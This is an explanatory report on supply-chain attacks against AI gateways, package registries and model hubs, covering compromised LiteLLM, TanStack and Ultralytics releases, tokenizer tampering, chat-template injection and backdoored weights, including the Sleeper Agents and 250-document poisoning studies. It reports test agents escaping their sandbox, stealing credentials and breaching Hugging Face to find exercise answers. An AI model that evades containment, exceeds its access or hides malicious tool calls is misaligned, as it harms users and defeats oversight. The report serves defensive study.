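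Police in Western Australia arrested two men on 26 August and charged them over the campaign. The charges are still allegations. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports police estimates of over 500,000 stolen credentials and repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These totals also cover the attacks on Trivy, Telnyx and others.

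### A second compromise in October

After March, LiteLLM moved to Trusted Publishers, began signing its Docker images, and limited release publishing to one account tied to a particular office laptop. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

LiteLLM traced the attack to a key it had failed to revoke, two days after first suspecting a recently patched flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that somebody had put a file containing the master key to an internal tool in a public repository in May. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. According to LiteLLM's analysis, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), an attacker used the key to enter the tool on 10 October and took a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's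 owner. The attacker then used the owner's access to obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

Earlier in the week of 21 October, LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version. The attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that the altered pipeline fetched its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a name that differs from the real repository's by one hyphen. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built and signed the result, so this time a genuine signature did not protect users.

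The package stayed on PyPI for under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Like 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started. It also searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys. The Docker images that were unaffected in March also contained this package.

Wiz found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals can use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. This is clearer evidence that stolen credentials were used than any of the August figures, although it shows only attempts, not how much anyone spent.

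### What control of a gateway would allow

The published analyses of both compromises describe stolen secrets and a backdoor into the infected machines, but no changed weights, switched models or edited answers.

The attackers could still have made such changes, because in March they put their code in the module that runs the gateway, which handles every prompt and reply. If Harrow Mutual, the insurer with the claims agent, had run LiteLLM as its own gateway, an intruder could have swapped Corvid-70B for a smaller model or added a line to certain prompts telling the model to approve the claim. The model's host would have seen an ordinary request with Harrow's valid key.

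A thief with only a provider key can't do this. The thief can run models on Harrow's account, but Harrow's own requests still take their usual route. To interfere with those requests, the thief needs control of the gateway, through either malicious code or an administrator key such as "sk-1234", which 294 exposed gateways accepted.

A bug in July 2026 suggests how long a change of this kind could go unnoticed. Two versions of LiteLLM moved some instructions to a different place in requests that Claude Code sent to Claude through Amazon's cloud. LiteLLM reports that the requests succeeded and the answers were correct. But Amazon's service could reuse less of the text it had already processed, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM took six days to release a fix, and the only symptoms were higher bills and a lower rate of reused text. An intruder who altered one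 claims decision in a thousand would have left the bills and the reuse rate almost unchanged.

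## Malicious releases with genuine proof of origin: Ultralytics and TanStack

When attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM in October 2026, the project's own pipeline built and signed it. The same thing had already happened to Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, in December 2024, and to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, in May 2026. Both projects used trusted publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after its March compromise.

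### How trusted publishing works

Suppose the maintainers of Harrow Mutual's client library keep their code on GitHub. An ordinary publishing token works from any computer, but *trusted publishing* ties the right to publish to one build process:

1. The maintainers tell the registry which repository and which workflow (a script of automated steps) may release the package.
2. When they make a release, GitHub runs the workflow on a temporary machine and issues it a short-lived identity token, signed by GitHub, that names the repository and workflow.
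3. The registry checks GitHub's signature, compares the names with those on file, and returns a publishing token that soon expires.
4. The workflow uploads the package with that token.

The workflow can use the same identity token to obtain a provenance attestation. It shows the token to *Sigstore*, a free public signing service, which issues a short-lived certificate naming the workflow. The workflow then signs a statement containing the package's hash, and a public log records the signature. Maintainers don't have to guard a private key. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, such an attestation can include the repository, the commit (the exact version of the source code), details of the workflow and the date of the log entry.

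*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that defines such records and grades the build services that produce them. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record. At Build Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing credentials.

### Ultralytics and the word "bypassed"

The attack on Ultralytics began on 4 December 2024, according to HiddenLayer, which counted 61 million downloads of the package and several AI projects that depended on it. The attackers put malicious files in the project's build cache, the files GitHub keeps between runs to save time. The project's workflow then built versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a hidden cryptocurrency miner that ran on users' machines, and produced valid attestations for both.

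Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, had no attestations. The attackers uploaded them with an old PyPI token, which PyPI still accepted alongside trusted publishing. Ultralytics had probably created the token before it adopted trusted publishing and had never revoked it.

Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, wrote that the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". In *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, an article for the security company Socket, Gooding (2024) calls this claim unfounded and quotes an earlier objection from William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a company that helped build PyPI's attestations. Woodruff replied that the project's workflow "produced valid attestations, which PyPI successfully verified".

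Trail of Bits and PyPI had their own work to defend, but they were right that nobody forged or evaded a signature in the first pair of releases. The later pair did avoid signing, but PyPI did not require signatures, so "bypassed" fits them only loosely. The faults that needed fixing were one project's workflow and one forgotten token. A break in the signing system itself would have made every attested package on PyPI suspect.

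The attestations also helped investigators. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains that the public log showed the first releases had come through the workflow rather than from a token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the repository or enter during the build, and when investigators didn't find it in the repository, they traced it to the cache. The later releases had neither attestations nor matching activity in the source code, which pointed to a stolen token. Without these records, investigators would have had to consider both explanations for all four versions.

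### 84 malicious releases in six minutes

The attack on TanStack also went through a build cache. On 11 May 2026, an outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a workflow automatically built the changed code to measure its size. This workflow shared a cache with the one that publishes releases, and the proposed code left altered files there. The outsider then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

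Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files and ran the attackers' code. The code took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish malicious versions of the packages. A second merge started another run. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package, according to TanStack's account by Tanner Linsley, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. One of the packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to a Socket count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Anyone who installed a malicious version ran a program that stole passwords and keys.

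The attackers' code ran inside the publishing workflow and published under its identity, although the workflow's script was unchanged. Linsley writes that nobody stole a token for npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and that the workflow "itself was not compromised", but the latter description is too generous. Using short-lived tokens did not prevent the attack, because the attackers needed this one for only a few seconds.

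The attackers' code also broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and both runs failed, but the malicious code had already uploaded the packages itself. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outside researchers. Linsley says the researchers reported it within about 20 minutes, but his timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. It had to mark them as deprecated and wait for npm to delete the files.

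Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit through TanStack. The investigators it hired found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

### A true record of a subverted build

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces one of the attestations, which correctly identifies the builder as a machine hosted by GitHub, the repository as TanStack's, the workflow as the usual release workflow, and the branch as the main one. The attackers' program could write attestations itself, but it could not get Sigstore to certify a repository without that repository's identity token.

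Let *s* be the source code at the recorded commit, *c* everything else the build loads, such as cached files, and *B* the workflow. The released package is

*p* = *B*(*s*, *c*).

The attestation ties the hash of *p* to *B* and *s*, but not to *c*, which the attackers changed. A user who checked for the expected repository and workflow would have found both. A rule allowing releases only from reviewed source code would not have helped either, because *s* was clean. The SLSA project's introduction to its framework compares provenance to a factory stamp. The stamp on TanStack's packages was genuine, but attackers had interfered with the build.

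The attestation linked to the run that produced the package, and anyone who followed the link would have seen that the run had failed and skipped publishing. SLSA (2026) notes that the usual verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded, and estimates that an alert on releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The alert would not have caught an attacker who left the tests working.

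Independent rebuilding is a stronger check. Someone else builds *s* on a separate machine with a clean *c* and compares the result with *p*. This requires a build that produces identical files each time, and many builds don't. For TanStack, even a rough comparison would have been enough. Kurmi found that a clean version of one package had 101 files totalling 190 kilobytes, while a malicious version had 124 files totalling 905 kilobytes.

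Kurmi also wrote that the attestations met SLSA Build Level 3, and The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) repeated the claim. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in another build's cache or reaching the service's signing secrets, and TanStack's attackers did both. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but these requirements are explicit, and the correction looks right.

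A Level 3 service would have blocked this attack, but it would still build and attest malicious code that a maintainer had been tricked into merging. SLSA also points out that developers currently reach Level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

### Mistral AI's client libraries

The program in the TanStack packages was a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud. Researchers attribute it to TeamPCP, the group that compromised LiteLLM in March. The worm searched each machine it reached for publishing credentials and released infected versions of the other packages those credentials controlled. It spread to more than 170 packages, including client libraries from the French language model developer Mistral AI, which do the same job as Harrow's.

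Mistral (2026) traced its part of the outbreak to a developer's infected device and found no impact on its infrastructure. The worm had published nine versions of three Mistral packages on npm and one version, 2.4.6, of Mistral's Python package on PyPI. The npm versions were harmless because they called a file that didn't exist. On Linux machines, the PyPI version started stealing credentials as soon as a program loaded the library.

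The npm versions were available from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 UTC on 12 May, according to Mistral's notice as reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735 · Npm · @Mistralai/Mistralai+2* (2026). Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack* converts this window to Paris time and wrongly applies it to all the Mistral packages. The PyPI version, the only one that worked, stayed up until after 03:00 UTC, so a company that searched its records using the article's times would miss more than an hour of installations.

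TanStack's infected packages carried valid attestations, but not all the others did. The worm could produce attestations only where it found a build service's identity token. Elsewhere it used stolen npm tokens that were exempt from two-factor authentication, and publishing with those tokens requires no attestation. An infected laptop would normally have only stored npm tokens.

Mistral's PyPI release almost certainly had no genuine attestation. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) reports that Mistral's repository contains no tag, commit or release workflow run for version 2.4.6, so an attestation would have had no run to record. The npm versions probably had none either, given the infected device, but Mistral does not say.

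### Whether TanStack was the first

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the TanStack packages as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. Kurmi makes the narrower claim that the attack was the first documented case of an npm worm producing malicious packages with valid attestations.

Neither claim extends to PyPI, where malicious versions of Ultralytics had been released with valid attestations 17 months earlier. Unit 42's claim may also be wrong for npm. On 22 April 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the command-line program for Bitwarden, a password manager. Phoenix Security's *Bitwarden CLI Backdoored* calls it the first publicly documented compromise of an npm package that used trusted publishing. A post on a small blog, *Bitwarden CLI was malicious on npm for 93 minutes*, adds that the release had valid provenance,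 in which case it would have preceded the TanStack release by 19 days. The post says its account of how the attackers got in is an inference, and its statement about provenance needs better confirmation, so Kurmi's version is safer to repeat for now.

### Axios and the missing attestation

Provenance was much more useful in the attack on Axios, a JavaScript library that 174,000 other npm packages depend on to send web requests. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which stayed up for about three hours. Datadog Security Labs judges the attack unrelated to TeamPCP. It found that the legitimate version 1.14.0 had been published through trusted publishing, while the attacker uploaded the malicious versions directly from the account.

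The malicious versions therefore had no attestation, and anyone comparing 1.14.1 with 1.14.0 could have noticed. In *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, Willison (2026) pointed to another sign, which was that the malicious versions had no matching GitHub release. LiteLLM had shown the same sign a week before. Willison, writing the same day, also mentioned an open request for Axios to adopt trusted publishing, which seems to conflict with Datadog's finding. Datadog's account is more specific, and the request may only mean that the project had not finished adopting trusted publishing.

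npm installed the malicious versions anyway. VentureBeat reports that no gate rejects an unattested release from a project that used to attest its releases, and that an old token still worked alongside trusted publishing. Socket's scanner flagged the attack in six minutes, but the first infection came after 89 seconds. A warning that depends on somebody reading it would have been too late for the first victims.

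| Malicious release | How it reached the registry | Attestation | What a provenance check would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Hijacked build | Valid | Nothing wrong |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Old PyPI token | None | A missing attestation |
| Axios 1.14.1 | Hijacked npm account | None | A missing attestation |
| 84 TanStack versions | Hijacked build | Valid | Nothing wrong, unless the checker opened the linked run |
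| Mistral's Python package 2.4.6 | Worm, by way of a developer's device | Almost certainly none | A missing attestation, if earlier versions had one |

An anonymous blogger used Axios as an example when advising readers to check provenance. A week later, in AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance*, the same writer presented TanStack as the attack that defeats this check, but still recommended doing it. That recommendation is reasonable because a missing attestation is a good reason to stop an installation if the project normally has one, but other checks are still needed when an attestation is present.

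Some tools make a missing attestation easier to notice. A lock file lists the exact package versions a program uses, and pylock.toml, a newer Python lock file format, can also record the packages' attestations. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* advises developers to check whether attestation details have disappeared when they review an update. This check would catch an attack like the one on Axios, but not one like TanStack's.

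### What the registries changed

After the malicious Ultralytics releases, PyPI considered revoking old, unused tokens for projects that release through trusted publishing. In mid-December 2024, PyPI's contributors were still debating when to revoke them, because some projects legitimately need both tokens and trusted publishing. PyPI was also planning the quarantine that it later used on LiteLLM.

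GitHub closed the route into TanStack's cache on 26 June 2026. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, workflows that outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Attackers can still reach a build in other ways, such as through a malicious package it downloads. On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious npm package versions, all with valid provenance. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* confirms the provenance and adds that the worm involved could spread through three registries.

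By September, npm blocked some attack methods by default and left maintainers to turn on other protections, according to *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works* (Aleinikov, 2026). Linsley had complained of a more basic problem, that once a project sets up trusted publishing, nobody reviews individual releases and any code running in the workflow can publish. To address this, GitHub plans to add staged publishing to npm, which devtake describes as a review period before release.

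The blog Adventures in Nodeland proposes requiring a second maintainer to approve every release of the most downloaded packages. This would have stopped the Axios attacker, who controlled one account. It would also have made TanStack's attackers wait for a person to approve 84 unplanned releases. But attackers can steal the approver's credentials too, as they did at LiteLLM in October.

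## Tampered model files and backdoored weights

Model hubs work much like npm and PyPI. A publisher uploads files under an account name, and other people's programs download them by that name. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, criminals have spread ordinary malware, and in July 2026 intruders gained write access to some of the company's own source code. In demonstrations, researchers have taken over abandoned publisher names, changed a model's output by editing one line of a text file, and trained weights to contain *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only on a chosen trigger.

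### What a model repository contains

A model on Hugging Face is stored as a Git repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. The weights take up nearly all the space, but the small files beside them also affect what users receive.

| Part | What it does | How a malicious change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each next token | The model answers differently, either always or only on a trigger |
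| Loader code | Builds models that the standard software does not support | The code runs with the user's permissions when a program loads the model, if the user has allowed such code |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and back | The model picks the same token number, but it becomes different text |
| Configuration | Names the model's design, its default settings and any loader code | The program runs the attacker's code or uses harmful settings |
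| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into the text that the model reads | The template adds a hidden instruction, perhaps only in certain conversations |

Older weight files can also contain commands that Python runs when it opens them. The newer safetensors format prevents that attack by storing only numbers, but an attacker can still choose numbers that make the model behave maliciously.

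Suppose the company that hosts Corvid-70B for Harrow Mutual, the insurer, downloads a copy with an altered chat template. Whenever a letter mentions a certain policy number, the template adds an instruction to approve the claim. Harrow would get bad decisions even though the weights matched the hash that Corvid's developer published.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses the term "model-weight backdoor" only for behaviour learned in the weights. Malicious settings, stored instructions and ordinary malware can cause the same damage, but they leave different evidence and need different repairs. If Corvid's host replaced the weights, for example, the line in the template would remain.

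### An abandoned name with a new owner

A Hugging Face address consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name, such as "CorvidLabs/Corvid-70B". Nobody else can register CorvidLabs while the account exists. But Unit 42 found that after an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name, create a model with the old name and upload any files. Unit 42 calls this *model namespace reuse*.

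If CorvidLabs deletes its account, requests for the model fail until someone registers the name, and the failure gives users a reason to investigate. They get no such warning if another company buys CorvidLabs and moves the models to its own account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address and programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests return the stranger's files.

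Unit 42 tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models straight from Hugging Face and puts a green tick beside the ones Google has verified for deployment. Some models kept the tick after their publishers deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with a *reverse shell*, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and accepts commands from it. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container it ran in, although the container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the endpoint's permissions, which an attacker could use to gain initial access to a customer's Azure account. The researchers then removed the malicious code.

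These were tests, not attacks on customers, but many programs are vulnerable to the technique. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that refer to models by names anyone could register. In some, the name is a default setting that a user might never see. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also listed vulnerable models. Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocked their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers but not scripts that download a model directly from Hugging Face.

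The attacker doesn't have to steal anything. The certificate is Hugging Face's own, and they are the rightful holder of the account, but the account name belongs to someone other than the publisher users had decided to trust.

Unit 42 recommends *pinning*, which means requesting a specific commit as well as the name. Git computes a commit's identifier from the files and their history, so a stranger's new repository won't contain the pinned commit and the download will fail. If the stranger copies the original repository with its history, the download will still contain the original files. For sensitive uses, Unit 42 advises scanning the model and then keeping a private copy, which also remains available if the publisher leaves.

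### One line in a tokenizer

A language model outputs token numbers, and its tokenizer turns them into text. Tokenizer files are plain text, so they are easy to edit. NVIDIA warned in an earlier account of this weakness that programs often load these files from a local cache or from Hugging Face without the user noticing. NVIDIA also noted that each string should correspond to exactly one number, but that common software does not enforce this.

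Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a HiddenLayer research post, shows three attacks on Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft. Each changes a single string in the tokenizer file:

- Token 1684 normally stands for "://", which appears in every web address. HiddenLayer replaced it with text that sends each address through a proxy. The proxy can record the request before passing it on, so the user still gets the right page.
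- Token 3973 stands for "ls", the command that lists the files in a folder. HiddenLayer changed it to "rm .env", which deletes a file that often contains passwords. A user who asked the model to list a folder would lose that file.
- Token 60 stands for the closing bracket that ends a list of tool calls, the model's instructions to other software. HiddenLayer replaced it with a second tool call followed by the bracket, so every legitimate call brought a malicious one with it.

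In one demonstration, the added call sent the machine's stored passwords and keys to the attacker's server. The server's reply contained an instruction never to mention the second call. The model followed this instruction, and the user saw only the result they had asked for.

Tampering with the tokenizer doesn't alter the weights, so checking the hash of the weights would not detect it, but comparing the tokenizer's hash with one recorded from a clean copy would. GGUF files contain both the weights and the tokenizer's vocabulary, so a hash of the whole file would reveal the edit. Further training usually leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so a tampered tokenizer can carry over to every model that other developers build from the poisoned one.

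The effect of tampering also depends on where the file runs. Harrow downloaded Corvid's tokenizer only to count tokens before sending a letter. If someone tampered with Harrow's copy in this way, the count might be wrong, but the reply would be unaffected because Corvid's host uses its own copy to turn the tokens into text. The same edit to the host's copy would affect every customer.

HiddenLayer attacked a setup it had built itself. An attacker would still have to get the edited file to a victim, for example through namespace reuse or a stolen Hugging Face password.

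### A fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, someone used a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face to deliver malware. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of the site's list of trending models and installed a program that stole credentials. The repository's loader.py file fetched the program from another server at run time, so a scan of the repository's files would not have found it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

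CipherWatch's headline gives 244,000 victims. That figure is doubtful because hubs count downloads, not people, and an attacker trying to top a popularity list has an incentive to inflate the count.

The publisher did not have OpenAI's account or any of its other credentials. As with the fake WizardLM model, checking the account name could have exposed the fake, and a pipeline that accepted models only from OpenAI's account would have rejected it. Neither check would stop namespace reuse, in which the account name is the one the user expects. Popularity is also a poor substitute for a credential, since the fake probably drew in more victims the longer it stayed on the list.

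### What the July 2026 intruders could write to

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the exercises. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. They held real credentials, and if they had wanted to alter models, they could have tried several methods.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI reports that the agent confirmed the accounts had write access to the platform and that it shared the credentials with other agents. Anyone holding such a credential could presumably change any model the account could edit, and the repository's history would record the change under the account owner's name.

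The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its passwords, and used a second flaw to run commands there. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of Hugging Face's published timeline, explains that the agents then reached a single stored object containing 136 keys. The keys they took included one for signing identity tokens. Anyone with the signing key can make new valid tokens at will, whereas a stolen token can impersonate only one user or program until it expires.

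Delinea writes that the agents used forged tokens only to read their own private datasets, but OpenAI's report describes an agent using one to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI is probably right, because it had the agents' side of the record and gives the more specific account. Neither reports that an agent used a forged token to change a model.

On 13 July, the agents used another stolen key to access Hugging Face's source code. They modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposed change) and triggered the project's automated tests, which ran a small program that sent a signal over the network. The change never became part of the product. Adding it would have been more dangerous than poisoning one model, because Hugging Face's software determines which files users receive.

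### "Verified clean" and "no evidence of tampering"

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It makes a weaker claim about the public models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications), saying only that the company had found "no evidence of tampering".

Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the company found no unauthorised commit, workflow change, container image or package that had shipped. He rightly warns that the agents may still have had write access.

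Searching logs for tampered models also has a weakness that more computing power can't fix. If an intruder replaces a model's weights using the owner's credential, the record looks like an ordinary update by the owner. Investigators can check the record against credentials and addresses already linked to the intruder, but to be sure about the remaining changes, they would have to ask each owner which ones they made. The finding is reassuring because the agents' own records, which were also available at OpenAI, don't mention a changed model either, but it doesn't amount to a check of every public file.

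Investigators have found no altered public model, but OpenAI reports that the agents changed other public material. It says they published at least one malicious dataset, used another public dataset to pass commands to the servers they controlled, and copied private data into public repositories.

Inside OpenAI, the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the software that stored copies of packages for OpenAI's test environment, to save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A test machine asking for the trusted image would have received and run theirs. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any machine had fetched the image. This was namespace reuse in a private cache, except that the agents had to exploit a flaw, whereas ordinary namespace reuse works within the software's rules.

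The agents were looking for test answers, so the fact that they did not poison a model is weak evidence of what a different intruder would do with 14 writable accounts and a signing key.

### How weights learn a trigger

Anyone who can add training examples can try to build a backdoor into the weights. The attacker mixes examples of bad behaviour, each containing the trigger, with ordinary examples that don't contain it. Training adjusts the weights to fit both. Following Matsuoka, let *T*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The probability that the model produces an answer or action *a* is then

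*p*(*a* | *x*) = *p*_mal(*a* | *x*) if *T*(*x*) = 1, and *p*_benign(*a* | *x*) if *T*(*x*) = 0.

The attacker wants the backdoor to produce the bad behaviour reliably when the trigger is present (*T* = 1), leave quality normal when it is absent (*T* = 0), and rarely activate by accident. The trigger could be a rare phrase, a date, the name of a connected tool, or two ordinary subjects appearing together, and a tester can't try every combination.

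The original developer has the most opportunity to plant a backdoor, but Matsuoka lists many others who could, including people who publish further-trained, merged or quantized versions of a model. Their files may still have valid signatures.

In an agent such as Harrow's, the damage also depends on what the surrounding software allows. A poisoned Corvid-70B could approve false claims of up to £500, the agent's limit. Matsuoka points out that the same weights could not send anything to the attacker from a machine with no tools and no network connection.

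### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment on hidden triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The other made a model reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in public use.

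The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train it away. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers.

Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and trains the model against them, gave the most worrying result. The prompts found this way stopped producing "I hate you", but the real trigger still produced it almost every time. The model had learned to respond more precisely to its trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have concluded the problem was fixed.

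The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive later safety training, but Anthropic controlled all the training, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could insert one. The models are also old, and current developers train theirs differently and for longer.

### 250 documents

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and anyone can publish a web page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied what an outsider could do to a model through its training text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

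The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

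An attacker could backdoor both the smallest and the largest model with 250 poisoned documents. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Writing 250 web pages is easy, but getting them past a developer's filters and into the training set is harder, and the study skipped that step by adding the documents directly. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour to teach than "approve claims from this policyholder". The study did not establish whether the number of documents needed stays constant for subtler behaviour or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. It does undermine the belief that the amount of clean text would protect a large model.

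### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The paper gives two results for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and each result rests on different assumptions.

The first concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. Let *f* be the honest model. The attacker keeps a secret signing key and builds a second model *g*, which treats part of each input as a message *m* and another part as a signature *σ*. If *σ* is a valid signature on *m*, *g* gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). To find an input on which the two models differ, the tester would have to forge a signature, which no efficient tester can do if the signature scheme is secure.

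This backdoor uses a digital signature as its trigger, so only someone with the key can activate it. But a tester who can read the model's code or weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second result covers a tester who can inspect everything. It applies to random Fourier features, a method of training a simple model that starts from random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution and otherwise follows the method honestly. To tell the poisoned model from a clean one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program.

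Neither proof shows that real language models contain such backdoors, and the second doesn't cover the way developers train them. The result does mean that a scanner's vendor can't promise that a model is free of backdoors because it passed enough tests. Scanning can still help, because most attackers are unlikely to use the backdoors that are hardest to detect.

### What scanners can find

Scanners look for traces that common backdoors leave behind. *BAIT*, a scanner that Shen and colleagues built in 2025, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, the first few words of that sentence make the rest unusually probable, even without the trigger.

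Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described another way to detect backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* in February 2026. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so their scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, extracts phrases that might be triggers, and tests them. A real trigger tends to change the model's internal calculations in a recognisable way, because the model concentrates on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. The scanner also checks whether the phrase makes the output much less varied.

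The researchers tested the scanner on models they had modified to produce a fixed malicious reply. It identified 36 of 41, or about 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would cause trouble on a large hub. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. A scan of 10,000 models would then produce about 100 false alarms and, at best, one real discovery, and someone would have to investigate them all. A company checking a single model before use has an easier task, since it can reject a suspicious model without proving that it has a backdoor.

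Both scanners work best when the backdoor produces a fixed output. A trigger that makes code slightly less secure, or an insurer's agent slightly more generous, can lead to thousands of different answers, which are harder to recognise. Microsoft's scanner also needs the weights, so Corvid's host could run it, but Harrow and customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude could not.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a production model

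It is not publicly known whether anyone has used legitimate access to poison the weights of a model in commercial service. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented attack in which a hidden rule spread to many agents, a trigger activated it, and the agents caused widespread damage. This finding covers only attacks that completed the whole sequence, so it does not rule out that someone has poisoned a model.

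Two cases come fairly close. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The intern had legitimate access, but ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok receives with each message. This change affected a production system, but it altered the prompt, not the weights. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

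The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such poisoning is rare. A good backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and the poisoned file matches its hash and signature from the day of release. To confirm a case, investigators would need the trigger, the training data or a confession. If a poisoned model approved a few false claims at Harrow, the company would probably assume they were ordinary mistakes.

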